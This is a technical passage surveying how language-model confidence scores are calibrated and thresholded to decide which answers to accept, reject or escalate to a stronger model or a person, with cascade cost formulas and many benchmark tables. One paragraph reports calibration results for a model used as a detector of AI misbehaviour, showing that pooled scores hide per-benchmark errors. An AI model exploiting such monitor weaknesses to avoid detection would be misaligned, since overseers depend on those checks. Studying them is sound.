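A developer can leave the scores uncorrected and set the threshold at the raw score where answers are right 82% of the time. This escalates the same answers as correcting the scores first, if the correction preserves their order.

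A few labels can be enough to improve a model's calibration. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted messages into 77 categories with an average confidence of 88.1% and an accuracy of 79.5%. The calibration error was mostly in the middle of the scale, where answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting a temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the median calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels reduced it only to 0.058, because the temperature is a single number and can correct only one kind of distortion, however well it is estimated.

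Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 2.5% of those were wrong. Because these answers all have the same score, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones, so a system that must keep its error rate below 2.5% would have to escalate every answer. Islam found that 58% to 60% of messages could skip human review with a target error rate of 5%.

The right correction depends on the task and even on the type of question. Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das, which found that Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough on police reports of car crashes, so raising its confidence would have corrected them. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose one option from a list, slightly too low for single yes-or-no questions, and too high when it decided which of many labels applied to a text.

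Pooling tasks can hide calibration errors because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 31 benchmarks as a detector of bad behaviour by AI systems. The calibration error was 0.047 on the pooled data, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. Even perfect calibration would have given a median of 0.074, because each benchmark is small. A correction fitted on the pooled data would have changed little, even though most of the benchmarks needed one.

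Isotonic regression gave the largest improvement in these studies. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), it reduced calibration error on a holdout set from 0.124 to 0.008.

### Tests of thresholds for decision models

Decision models make it easy to skip choosing a threshold, because their interfaces turn a probability into a yes or no at 0.50 by default. In the apartment-leasing test, Hamel Husain and Saha compared six models' error probabilities with people's pass or fail labels on 100 logs. They give a hypothetical example in which every failure scores 0.40 and every passing log scores 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the default of 0.50 would miss every failure.

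They tuned each threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged logs that are failures) and recall (the share of failures that the model flags). They used five-fold cross-validation, choosing the threshold on four fifths of the logs, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been the test set.

Husain and Saha also asked which models could reach 80% on both precision and recall, their minimum for an automatic alert. Perplexity's model, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API could, but Jev, Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash fell short at every threshold. Tuning helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three qualifying models, but it couldn't make up for poor ranking.

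With only 100 logs, models that scored near the minimum could easily have fallen on the other side of it. If half the logs were failures, a measured recall of 80% would be compatible with a true recall of about 67% to 89%.

Tuning for F1 is also different from minimising cost. *Just Ask Jev* notes that, for a calibrated score, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is 0.84, the system should flag logs with a failure probability above 0.42. With a perfect check, the cost formula sets the threshold at c/L, so 0.42 is right only if a check costs 42% as much as a missed failure. If a check costs 10% as much, the threshold should be 0.10, and tuning for F1 would leave many failures unchecked.

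In *Just Ask Jev*, fitting the threshold on ten labels instead of using the default raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, and fitting it by cross-validation raised it to 0.82. The gain came from benchmarks whose labels the researchers had not validated, mostly from four of these where Jev ranked cases well but gave failures low scores.

A threshold that suits one task can be much too high or too low for another. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) gave Jev and an open model, Laya, an extra option for cases where none of the listed answers was right. For each of four tasks, the researchers set a threshold on that option's probability to catch as many of these cases as possible while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the others. Jev's thresholds ranged from 0.06 to 0.98.

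Like Snowflake's model, Jev returns a "confidence" that differs from the top probability. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) gives the formula for Jev's confidence as (Kp₁ − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and p₁ is the top probability. With four options, a threshold of 0.82 on the top probability is the same as 0.76 on Jev's confidence.

### Promising a target error rate

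A company may want to promise that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. A threshold with a measured error rate under 5% on a sample of labelled answers may not meet that promise, because the measured rate varies by chance. If 4 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 7.8% at 90% confidence. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes makes the problem worse, because that threshold is more likely to have passed by luck.

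Brom and Weigang measured how often such promises fail. In 190 evaluations of Jev and versions of Laya, they repeatedly drew labelled answers, used them to set the threshold, and tested it on the same kind of data. The promise failed in 147 evaluations when the threshold was based on the measured error rate, but held in all 190 when a method called Learn then Test was used to set the threshold from an upper confidence bound.

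The cautious method needs enough labeled answers to establish a low error rate. If all n accepted answers in the labeled sample are correct, the upper bound on the error rate at 90% confidence is 1 − 0.1^(1/n). This bound falls to 5% at n = 45 and to 1% at n = 230. A single error in the sample considerably increases the number of labels needed to reach either bound.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this kind of guarantee to a cascade of language models that judge which of two responses to the same request is better. The aim is for the accepted judgements to agree with the majority of human annotators at a rate the user selects, such as 90%.

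The program sets each judge's threshold with a procedure called fixed sequence testing:

1. It begins with a very strict threshold and counts the accepted judgements that disagree with people in a labelled set.
2. It computes an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. If the bound is within the target, it tries a slightly lower threshold.
3. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

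Because the order is fixed in advance, the guarantee fails only if the program wrongly passes the first threshold whose true disagreement rate is too high. This limits the chance of failure to the chosen level (10% in the tests) without a correction for trying many thresholds. The first threshold must accept enough labelled cases, however. If it accepts only five, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is far above any useful target, and the procedure stops without passing any threshold.

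In the cascade, Mistral 7B judges first. Cases on which it isn't confident go to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and those on which GPT-3.5 Turbo isn't confident go to GPT-4 Turbo. The program sets each later threshold using only the labelled cases that earlier judges passed on, and divides the 10% chance of failure among the three judges. If GPT-4 Turbo isn't confident either, the system gives no judgement, and a person would have to decide.

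Jung and colleagues measured the judge's confidence using "simulated annotators". They showed the judge five examples of one person's preferences and asked it to predict that person's choice. They repeated this with examples from four other people and averaged the probabilities. Confidence is low if the predictions differ. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, using this method instead of the plain token probability raised GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

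Most of that gain seems to come from averaging over several different prompts, and may have little to do with simulating people. When the examples carried random labels instead of real preferences, AUROC was still 0.71 and calibration error 0.11.

The next table compares three ways of setting the threshold. Each was tested on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 labelled cases each time. The target was 90% agreement for summaries of Reddit posts and 85% for chatbot responses. "Target met" is the share of splits in which agreement reached the target.

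| Threshold | Summaries, coverage | Summaries, target met | Chatbots, coverage | Chatbots, target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the target (GPT-4 Turbo alone) | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| From measured agreement (GPT-4 Turbo alone) | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| From fixed sequence testing (cascade) | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold equal to the target agreement rate assumes perfect calibration, and on chatbot responses this almost never met the target. Setting it from measured agreement met the target about half the time, as expected for an estimate with no safety margin. The cascade met the target in just over 90% of splits while accepting about as many judgements. GPT-4 Turbo made only 17.5% of the judgements the cascade accepted on chatbot responses.

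The guarantee concerns agreement with people's preferences, which can be mistaken. It is also an average over accepted cases, so the judges could be much less reliable on some topics. It covers only the judgements the cascade accepts, and at these targets the cascade left roughly 40% of the comparisons undecided.

### Accept, reject or escalate

A system that can easily generate another answer has a third option: it can discard a poor answer without further checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies when to do this. A weak verifier, such as a second language model, gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. A strong verifier, such as a person, determines whether the answer is right but takes more resources.

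Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost A, and rejecting a right one cost B. If w is calibrated, the expected cost of accepting is A(1 − w) and that of rejecting is Bw. Choosing the cheapest action at each score gives two thresholds:

- reject if w < 1/B
- accept if w > 1 − 1/A
- escalate if w is between them

With A = 10 and B = 5, the system rejects answers below 0.2, accepts those above 0.9 and escalates the rest. The upper threshold is the same as in the formula for a perfect check. If A and B are both 1.5, the lower threshold is above the upper one, so errors do too little harm to ever justify a strong check.

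Calibrated scores save strong checks only if many of them are close to 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

#### Adjusting the thresholds during use

The Selective Strong Verification (SSV) algorithm doesn't require calibrated scores. The user sets two limits: α, the share of wrong answers the system may accept, and β, the share of right answers it may reject. SSV then adjusts the thresholds as the strong verifier returns results.

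Each time the strong verifier finds a wrong answer, SSV raises the upper threshold by η(1 − α)/q if the answer scored above it, and lowers it by ηα/q otherwise. Here η is the step size and q is the probability the system had of choosing to check that answer. The threshold settles where a share α of the wrong answers score above it. SSV adjusts the lower threshold in the same way, using right answers and β.

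The system always checks answers between the thresholds, so q is 1 for them. It also checks a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these random checks, the upper threshold could drift so low that the system accepts nearly everything and never detects the errors. Dividing by q compensates for the answers it doesn't check. With η = 0.01, α = 0.15 and q = 0.1, finding a wrong answer in the accept region raises the threshold by 0.085, while finding one between the thresholds lowers it by 0.0015.

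Kiyani and colleagues proved that the share of wrong answers that get accepted stays below α plus a margin, whatever questions arrive and however bad the weak verifier is. The margin shrinks as wrong answers accumulate. With η = 0.05, random checks on 10% of automatic decisions and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.32 after 1,000 wrong answers and 0.03 after 100,000, so a target of 5% guarantees little at first. In the experiments, however, error rates ended close to their targets, between 0.043 and 0.054 when both targets were 0.05.

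SSV's limit also differs from selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the tests, the first model got 92% of the easier mathematics problems right and 48% of the hardest. If the system accepts 15% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones in both cases, selective risk is about 2% on the easier problems and 19% on the hardest. A company that wants to promise an error rate among accepted answers would have to change α as the first model's accuracy changes.

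#### Results on Sudoku and mathematics

In one test, GPT-4o mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. A DeepSeek model was the weak verifier, and a program that knew the solution was the strong one. The table's last column is a baseline calculated for the same average number of strong checks. It shows the accuracy if the strong verifier checked every step on a random share of the puzzles and none on the others.

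| Limits (α = β) | Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Random share of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 5.32 | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.87 | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 42.1% | 37.7% |
| 0.10 | 1.24 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| No strong checks | 0 | 33.6% | 33.6% |

With limits of 0.01, the system solved almost as many puzzles as with full checking and made 46% fewer strong checks. It did much better than the random baseline at moderate limits but no better at 0.30.

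On the hardest mathematics problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 strong checks when it checked everything. The reduction in strong checks was smaller because the weak verifier was less informative, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.88 on the easiest problems. In all these tests, the strong verifier had the right answer. Human reviewers and larger models make mistakes, so if one of them were the strong verifier, the guarantee would apply to agreement with that verifier rather than to correctness.

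### What happens when the questions change?

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on responses from some chatbots and applying them to responses from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of splits.

Thresholds become less reliable as inputs differ more from the data used to set them. When Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev in English to guarantee 95% accuracy, the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Ordinary typing mistakes also broke guarantees based on clean text. Even on newly collected examples of the same task, thresholds with a confidence bound failed to meet their guarantee in two of six cases.

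A threshold that suits one type of question may not suit another, even within one field. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Jev's probabilities were close to its accuracy on examination questions but too high on descriptions of patients, though there were only 52 of these. When the list of options left out the right diagnosis, a threshold of 0.90 would have accepted a wrong diagnosis in six of the nine model set-ups tested.

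SSV's guarantee still holds after such changes because it assumes nothing about the questions. But it limits only the average share of wrong answers accepted over the whole history, which can hide a period when the system accepts many of them. Suppose the system accepts 500 of the first 10,000 wrong answers, then 500 of the next 1,000 when a new kind of question arrives. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 9%. The average can also hide a type of question on which the system accepts most wrong answers, because the thresholds depend only on the score.

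When Brom and Weigang simulated changes that made a model less accurate, retesting the threshold in every period kept the error rate within the promised limit most often. Each retest needs new labels. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is at most 5%, each period needs at least 45 accepted answers that have been checked for correctness, and more if any of them are wrong.

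## What does escalation cost, and does a better signal repay its own cost?

Because a cascade runs the first model on every question, its average cost per question is

C = c₁ + c_s + e·c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second models on one question, c_s is the cost of computing the confidence score, and e is the share of questions the system escalates.

Suppose the first model costs 1 unit per question, the second costs 20, and the system escalates 20% of its questions. If the uncertainty score adds no cost, the average is 5 units per question (1 for the first model and 4 for escalation), a quarter of the cost of sending everything to the second model. If the score requires ten extra answers from the first model, the average rises to 15 units, which removes two thirds of the saving.

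The cascade costs less than using the second model for everything only if the escalated share e is below 1 − (c₁ + c_s)/c₂. In this example, that limit is 95% with the free score and 45% with the ten extra answers. If the second model cost only three times as much as the first, ten extra answers would make the cascade more expensive no matter how small e was.

A better score that costs c_s per question uses money that could instead pay to escalate a further c_s/c₂ of the questions. In the example, ten extra answers per question cost as much as escalating another 50% of the questions. A paid score is worth having only if the better selection gains more than those extra escalations would.

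### Which scores are free?

*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) lists token entropy and the log-probability of the answer among the scores that need no extra queries. Self-verification needs one more query, while sampled-answer entropy and semantic entropy need several extra answers.

The score that *Free Lunch Uncertainty* proposes requires extra computation unless the system already writes several candidate answers in parallel. Scores that require no extra computation can also be combined without adding any. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the proposed score had an AUROC of 0.844 alone and 0.878 when combined with three other such scores.

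Bouchard excluded repeated sampling and confidence stated in words because they require extra model runs, which add to the expense that a cascade is meant to reduce. *UCCI* (2026), which studies a cascade that extracts structured data from text, avoided semantic entropy for a similar reason. Of the three scores it compared, none of which needs extra runs, the margin gave the best trade-off between cost and accuracy, probably because whether such an output is right depends on a few tokens.

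The computation adds up quickly for an agent, which needs a score at every step. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, computed 14 scores from the token distributions at each step, with at most a few extra scoring passes, and left out methods that need several generations per step. Self-verification generates little text, but the model may have to reread the whole task history. If that history is 8,000 tokens long and the system hasn't stored the model's earlier computations, checking 30 steps means reading up to 240,000 tokens.

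### A test with two small models

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared scores that need no extra computation with scores that do, using 8,398 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Qwen3-0.6B answered first, and Qwen3-1.7B served as the further check. Both models answered with a single letter.

Researchers tested two ways of using one extra run to check a model's answer. The first runs a copy of the model with its weights rounded to fewer bits and measures the probability that copy gives to the original answer. The second asks the original model the question again with every option moved along by one position, and measures the probability it still gives to its original answer. On a question about John Stuart Mill's view of justice, a small model gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.894, which fell to 0.090 after the options were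 moved.

The table gives each score's AUROC on half the questions. The cost is the amount of weight data the computer reads, where 1 is the amount read in an ordinary run of the model that answered.

| Score | Extra cost | AUROC, 0.6B model | AUROC, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Top probability | 0 | 0.680 | 0.766 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.671 | 0.763 |
| Lower-precision copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
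| Shifted options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The lower-precision copy added almost nothing because it was mostly uncertain about the same questions. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, compared with 0.47 for shifted options. Shifting the options also helped among the most confident third of the small model's answers, 29.5% of which were wrong. Within that third, the AUROC was 0.755 with shifted options and 0.673 with entropy.

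Using more units didn't help further. Three extra option orders took three units and gave about the same AUROC as one extra order. Four heavily rounded copies took 2.17 units and did much worse than entropy, which needs no extra units.

### Why does entropy barely beat random selection?

The next table shows the whole cascade's accuracy on all questions. The small model alone got 49.5% right and the larger one 67.5%. The oracle uses both models' results to choose which questions to escalate, so its accuracy is the upper limit for any score.

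| Share escalated | Random | Entropy | Shifted options | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| 20% | 53.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 59.1% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 76.5% |

Escalating 20% of the questions gained 4.4 points when they were selected by entropy, compared with 3.5 when they were selected at random. The oracle gained 20 points because it escalated only questions that the small model got wrong and the larger one got right.

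The oracle's highest accuracy was 76.5%, so both models were wrong on the other 23.5% of the questions. The small model was wrong and the larger one right on 27%. The larger model's accuracy was only 67.5%, so it must also have got 9% wrong that the small one got right. Escalating every question would therefore have corrected about 53% of the small model's errors and replaced about 18% of its right answers with wrong ones.

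Entropy did help find wrong answers, as 65.8% of the small model's answers were wrong in the least confident third, compared with 50.5% overall. If the escalated fifth had a similar error rate, and the larger model had corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at its average rates, the gain would have been about 5.8 points. The actual gain was smaller because questions that are hard for the small model tend to be hard for the larger one too.

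Bouchard derived a formula for this effect. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the two models, the average advantage over random escalation, taken over all shares from 0 to 100%, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same score does this for the second model's answers. A score that reflects difficulty for both models raises both terms, but AUROC₂ is subtracted.

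For Khan and T's models, entropy's AUROC of 0.686 on the full set of questions gives a first term of about 4.6 points. If AUROC₂ were 0.65, the second term would be 3.3 points and the advantage would be only 1.4 points. Joining the results in the table with straight lines gives an average advantage of about 1.2 points, so an AUROC₂ near 0.65 is plausible.

Bouchard also tested the effect with simulated scores that all detected the first model's errors equally well, with an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores depended only on whether that model was right, their advantage over random escalation was between 3.2 and 5.7 points on five benchmarks. When the scores depended as much as possible on difficulty shared with the other models, the advantage fell to between −1.8 and 2.0 points. A developer who compared the scores only by AUROC would have seen no difference.

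Shifting the options may have worked so much better than entropy in the cascade because it exposes errors that a larger model may not share. A small model makes these errors when it favors options in a particular position.

### The comparison at equal cost

At the same share of escalated questions, shifting the options beats entropy, but it needs an extra run of the small model on every question. If that run costs 1 unit, a run of the larger model costs 3.2. Escalating 20% of the questions therefore costs an average of 0.64 units per question, less than the extra run used to select them.

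With shifted options and 20% of questions escalated, the system uses 1.64 units per question beyond the first run. A system using entropy, which requires no extra computation, can escalate 51% of questions with the same amount. Khan and T found that entropy then reaches 61.3% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for shifted options. The lower-precision copy is also less accurate than entropy when both use the same amount of computation, at 54.7% compared with 59.3%.

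The comparison leaves out a possible benefit of asking twice, that the system can answer from the average of the two sets of probabilities. Doing this for every question raised the small model's accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%. But averaging only the 20% of answers flagged by shifted options gave 52.0%, and the cascade already sends those questions to the larger model. Averaging the rest would add about 0.3 points, far too little to close the gap.

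Whether shifted options justify a second run of the small model depends on the price of the larger one. Shifted options reach 56.7% accuracy by escalating 20% of the questions, while entropy has to escalate about 32.5% to match that (interpolated from the table). At this accuracy, shifted options are the better choice if the larger model costs more than eight times as much as the small one, because entropy's extra escalations then cost more than the second run. If the larger model kept its accuracy but cost 100 times as much as the small one, the cascade would cost the equivalent of 22 small-model runs per question with shifted options and 33.5 with entropy. A person's time is usually far more expensive than either model, so a second run of a small model can easily be worthwhile before human review.

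Price also determines whether the cascade is worthwhile. Khan and T's random baseline runs the small model on every question, but a system that chooses at random could skip that run for the questions it sends to the larger model. The entropy cascade that reaches 61.3% costs 2.64 units per question in total. For the same total, a system could send a random 75% of the questions directly to the larger model and answer the rest with the small one, which would give about 62.9%.

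So with these two models, entropy's ranking doesn't justify the cost of running the small model first. With 20% of questions escalated, it would if the larger model cost more than about 5.5 times as much as the small one and the accuracies stayed the same. Shifted options are even less worthwhile. A cascade that uses them to escalate half of the questions costs 3.6 units and gets 63.3% right, while the larger model alone costs 3.2 units and gets 67.5% right.

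These figures count only the weight data the computer reads. The actual time and price depend on the hardware and on how many questions it processes at once, and Khan and T did not measure speed. They tested only small models from one family, using multiple-choice questions.

Cascades with free scores do better when there are more models to choose from. In Bouchard's tests with eight models, the best pairs gained 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a cascade to use three to five models instead of two did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

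### Does self-verification repay an extra run?

Phalod compared self-verification with the two free scores that use each option's full text, the average and the sum of its token log-probabilities. For self-verification, the model judged the option with the highest average. The table gives the AUROC of each score with the standard prompt.

| Test and model | Average | Sum | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
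| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

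The extra run helped most with Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, where AUROC rose from 0.555 with the average to 0.886 with self-verification. With an error limit of 10%, the system could accept 46% of answers using self-verification, compared with 33% using the sum and 1% using the average.

On TruthfulQA, the free sum did better than self-verification for all four models in the table. TinyLlama-1.1B, the fifth model, had an AUROC of 0.363 with self-verification, so it tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. A model that has learned a common misconception will probably also rate an answer that repeats it as correct, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this as the cause.

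Describing the task as an audit in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620, but it made little difference to any model on ARC-Challenge.

The comparison with the sum isn't quite like for like, because Phalod judged the sum on the answers that the sum selected. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B's average selected the right answer 60.2% of the time. Among the 80% of the sum's answers with the highest scores, 23.5% were wrong. Even if the other 20% were all wrong, 61.2% of the sum's answers would have been right, so the sum must have selected the right answer more often than the average did.

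This helps explain why self-verification had a higher error rate than the sum at 80% coverage, 27.1% compared with 23.5%, despite having a much higher AUROC for this model. At 50% coverage, where ranking matters more, self-verification had the lower error rate, 12.1% compared with 14.8%. Phalod didn't test using the sum to select the answer and then asking the model to verify it.

The scores that need no extra run may also be weaker in this study than they need to be. In Khan and T's tests, Qwen3-1.7B answered ARC-Challenge questions with a single letter and got 71.7% right, and the entropy over the letters had an AUROC of 0.793. Qwen3-1.7B is newer than Qwen2.5-7B but much smaller. Some of self-verification's large gain may therefore come from comparing it with a poor way of scoring the options, and a developer should try the letter probabilities before adding another run.

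### When errors have to be rare

A check that uses extra tokens is easier to justify when the error rate has to be very low. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, describe each check by how often it accepts right answers, how often it accepts wrong ones, and how many tokens it generates. They measured these on 2,326 answers to MATH-500 problems, of which 99 (4.3%) were wrong.

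The free check in the table accepts an answer if its average log-probability is above a threshold. The new-solution check solves the problem again and accepts the answer if the results match. In the backward probe, one model writes reasoning that leads to the proposed answer, and another tries to recover the answer from that reasoning. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the error rate among accepted answers after a single check.

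| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tokens written | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 61.9% | 30.3% | 0 | 2.1% |
| Self-verification | 72.5% | 54.5% | 0 | 3.2% |
| Backward probe, 1.7B model | 63.9% | 12.5% | 1,034 | 0.9% |
| New solution, 1.7B model | 79.5% | 10.6% | 4,801 | 0.6% |
| New solution, 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 5,384 | 0.5% |

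Self-verification was a poor check here, since it accepted more than half of the wrong answers. It is counted as generating no tokens, but the model still has to reread the solution. Checking against new solutions accepted more of the right answers than self-verification did, and only about a third as many of the wrong ones. New solutions from the 1.7B model worked almost as well as those from the 8B model and used about a fifth as much compute, measured by weighting tokens by model size.

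A system can also decide how many checks to run as it goes, for example by solving the problem again until two results agree with the answer or two disagree. If a check accepts with probability p, two agreements come first with probability p²(3 − 2p). With the figures for the 8B model, the system would accept 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, after two or three solutions in each case. The 2% is too low if the model tends to repeat the same mistake, because the formula treats the solutions as independent.

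PriceCheck, the system that Lee and colleagues built from such rules, accepted 76.1% of the answers on average and kept its error rate below a target of 1.5% in all 15 splits of the data. Neither free log-probability nor self-verification met the statistical test for any target from 0.5% to 2%, although both ranked answers better than chance. When all three accepted the same share of answers, PriceCheck let through 44 wrong ones across the splits, compared with 295 for log-probability and 372 for self-verification.

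A cascade of checks can start with the backward probe and use new solutions only for the answers the probe leaves unclear. When the program searched for the acceptable rule that needed the least compute, it selected a cascade like this in three of five tests. These cascades took under a third of the compute needed to use new solutions for every answer.

### Choosing how many answers to sample

A score can also determine how much computation each question gets, rather than just trigger a single fixed check. *Seer Self-Consistency* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses quick answers to decide how many full reasoning chains a model should write before taking a majority vote.

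Their system, SeerSC, first makes the model answer 64 times without reasoning. For reasoning models, it adds text to the prompt that closes the reasoning section immediately. It then computes the entropy of these answers, giving more weight to those with a higher average token log-probability. The thresholds are a tenth and a third of the maximum entropy, which is 4.16 nats for 64 answers:

- below 0.42 nats, the model writes one reasoning chain
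- from 0.42 to 1.39 nats, it writes half of the full number
- above 1.39 nats, it writes the full number, which is between 8 and 32 depending on the test

If 58 of 64 equally weighted quick answers are 12 and the other six are 15, the entropy is 0.31 nats, so the model writes only one chain.

The table compares this with always writing the full number. Tokens are in thousands per question.

| Model and test | Accuracy, full number | Accuracy, SeerSC | Tokens, full number | Tokens, SeerSC |
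|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.9% | 93.0% | 29.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 74.1% | 344.4 | 315.6 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, GPQA | 63.0% | 62.5% | 70.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, GPQA | 57.6% | 57.1% | 24.4 | 13.0 |

SeerSC cut token use by up to 47%, but by only 8% with the DeepSeek model on the hard AIME problems, because most of those problems needed many chains. SeerSC is also faster because it sets the number of chains in advance and runs them together, whereas methods that stop sampling once the answers agree have to wait for earlier chains. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model took 5.3 seconds per problem with SeerSC, 8.4 with the full number of chains and 12.4 with one of the stopping methods. The 64 quick answers took less than 1% of the total time on AIME 2024.

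On MATH-500, SeerSC's use of entropy to allocate chains does somewhat better than random allocation would. One chain per problem gives 90.0% accuracy in 1.1 seconds, and eight give 93.9% in 8.4 seconds. Giving eight chains to a random 58% of the problems and one to the rest would take about 5.3 seconds and give 92.2% accuracy, compared with SeerSC's 93.0%.

That difference may be slightly overstated, because the thresholds may have been tuned on the test questions. The paper describes choosing them on training problems, but the accuracies and times it lists for that step exactly match its MATH-500 test results.

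### Choosing how long to think

Some models can answer either directly or after a long stretch of reasoning. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such models. The model first writes two quick drafts without reasoning, and the system accepts the answer if both drafts agree. If they disagree, the model answers again with reasoning, and the average token entropy of the drafts determines how many tokens it may use.

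The researchers set that budget by fitting a curve to the number of reasoning tokens the model had needed on other runs. The curve never falls as entropy rises, and the system multiplies its prediction by 1.5 to leave some room. Fitting the curve doesn't require the correct answers, but 71 of the 100 problems used for it were also in the test set.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B got 76.6% right without reasoning and 85.6% when it always reasoned. DART got 88.2% right. It accepted answers drafted without reasoning on 78% of the problems, and 90.8% of those answers were correct. Accepting drafts on a random 78% of the problems and reasoning on the rest would have given about 78.6% overall, so agreement between the drafts was a very good guide to which problems needed more work. DART's gain over always reasoning could be due to chance.

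DART used 67% fewer reasoning tokens but only 35% fewer tokens in total, because the drafts also use tokens. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, it used 45% fewer reasoning tokens but only 9% fewer in total, and accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with constant reasoning. The average time on MATH-500 fell from 67.6 seconds to 29.5, a larger drop than in total tokens, because the two drafts run at the same time.

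An oracle that chose the better mode for each MATH-500 problem would have got 91.2% right. In 36 of DART's 59 errors, both drafts gave the same wrong answer. Such shared errors are a worse problem on multiple-choice tests, where two drafts can easily agree by chance. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.6, both drafts will choose it 36% of the time. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, agreement had almost no relation to whether the model would be right after reasoning, and the researchers don't recommend DART for such questions.

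DART's results on programming problems look even better, but the system accepted a draft only if both drafts passed the same tests later used to grade the answer. Few real systems would have those tests.

The evidence for the entropy-based budget is weaker than the evidence for agreement. In a separate run on 400 problems with stricter marking, DART scored 69.3% with a fixed budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens and 71.3% with 49,000. The budget seems to have had little effect on accuracy, perhaps because the drafts settled most of the problems. A trained router with access to both signals also gave agreement far more weight than entropy.

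The researchers also tried self-verification in place of the second draft. In a pilot on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B judged its own drafts without reasoning, and the system escalated any draft the model didn't approve. This caught only 22.2% of the wrong drafts. The reported rates work out to 6 of the 27 wrong drafts and 7 of the 44 correct ones being escalated. Escalating 13 drafts at random would have caught about five wrong ones. Using the probability of "yes" instead of the model's written verdict might have ranked the drafts better, but the pilot didn't test this.

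## Does the further check correct the answers sent to it?

A further check can correct a wrong answer, make a right one wrong or have no effect on accuracy. The change in accuracy is the share of answers it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. A confidence score estimates only whether the first answer is wrong, so the least certain answers don't always gain the most from a check.

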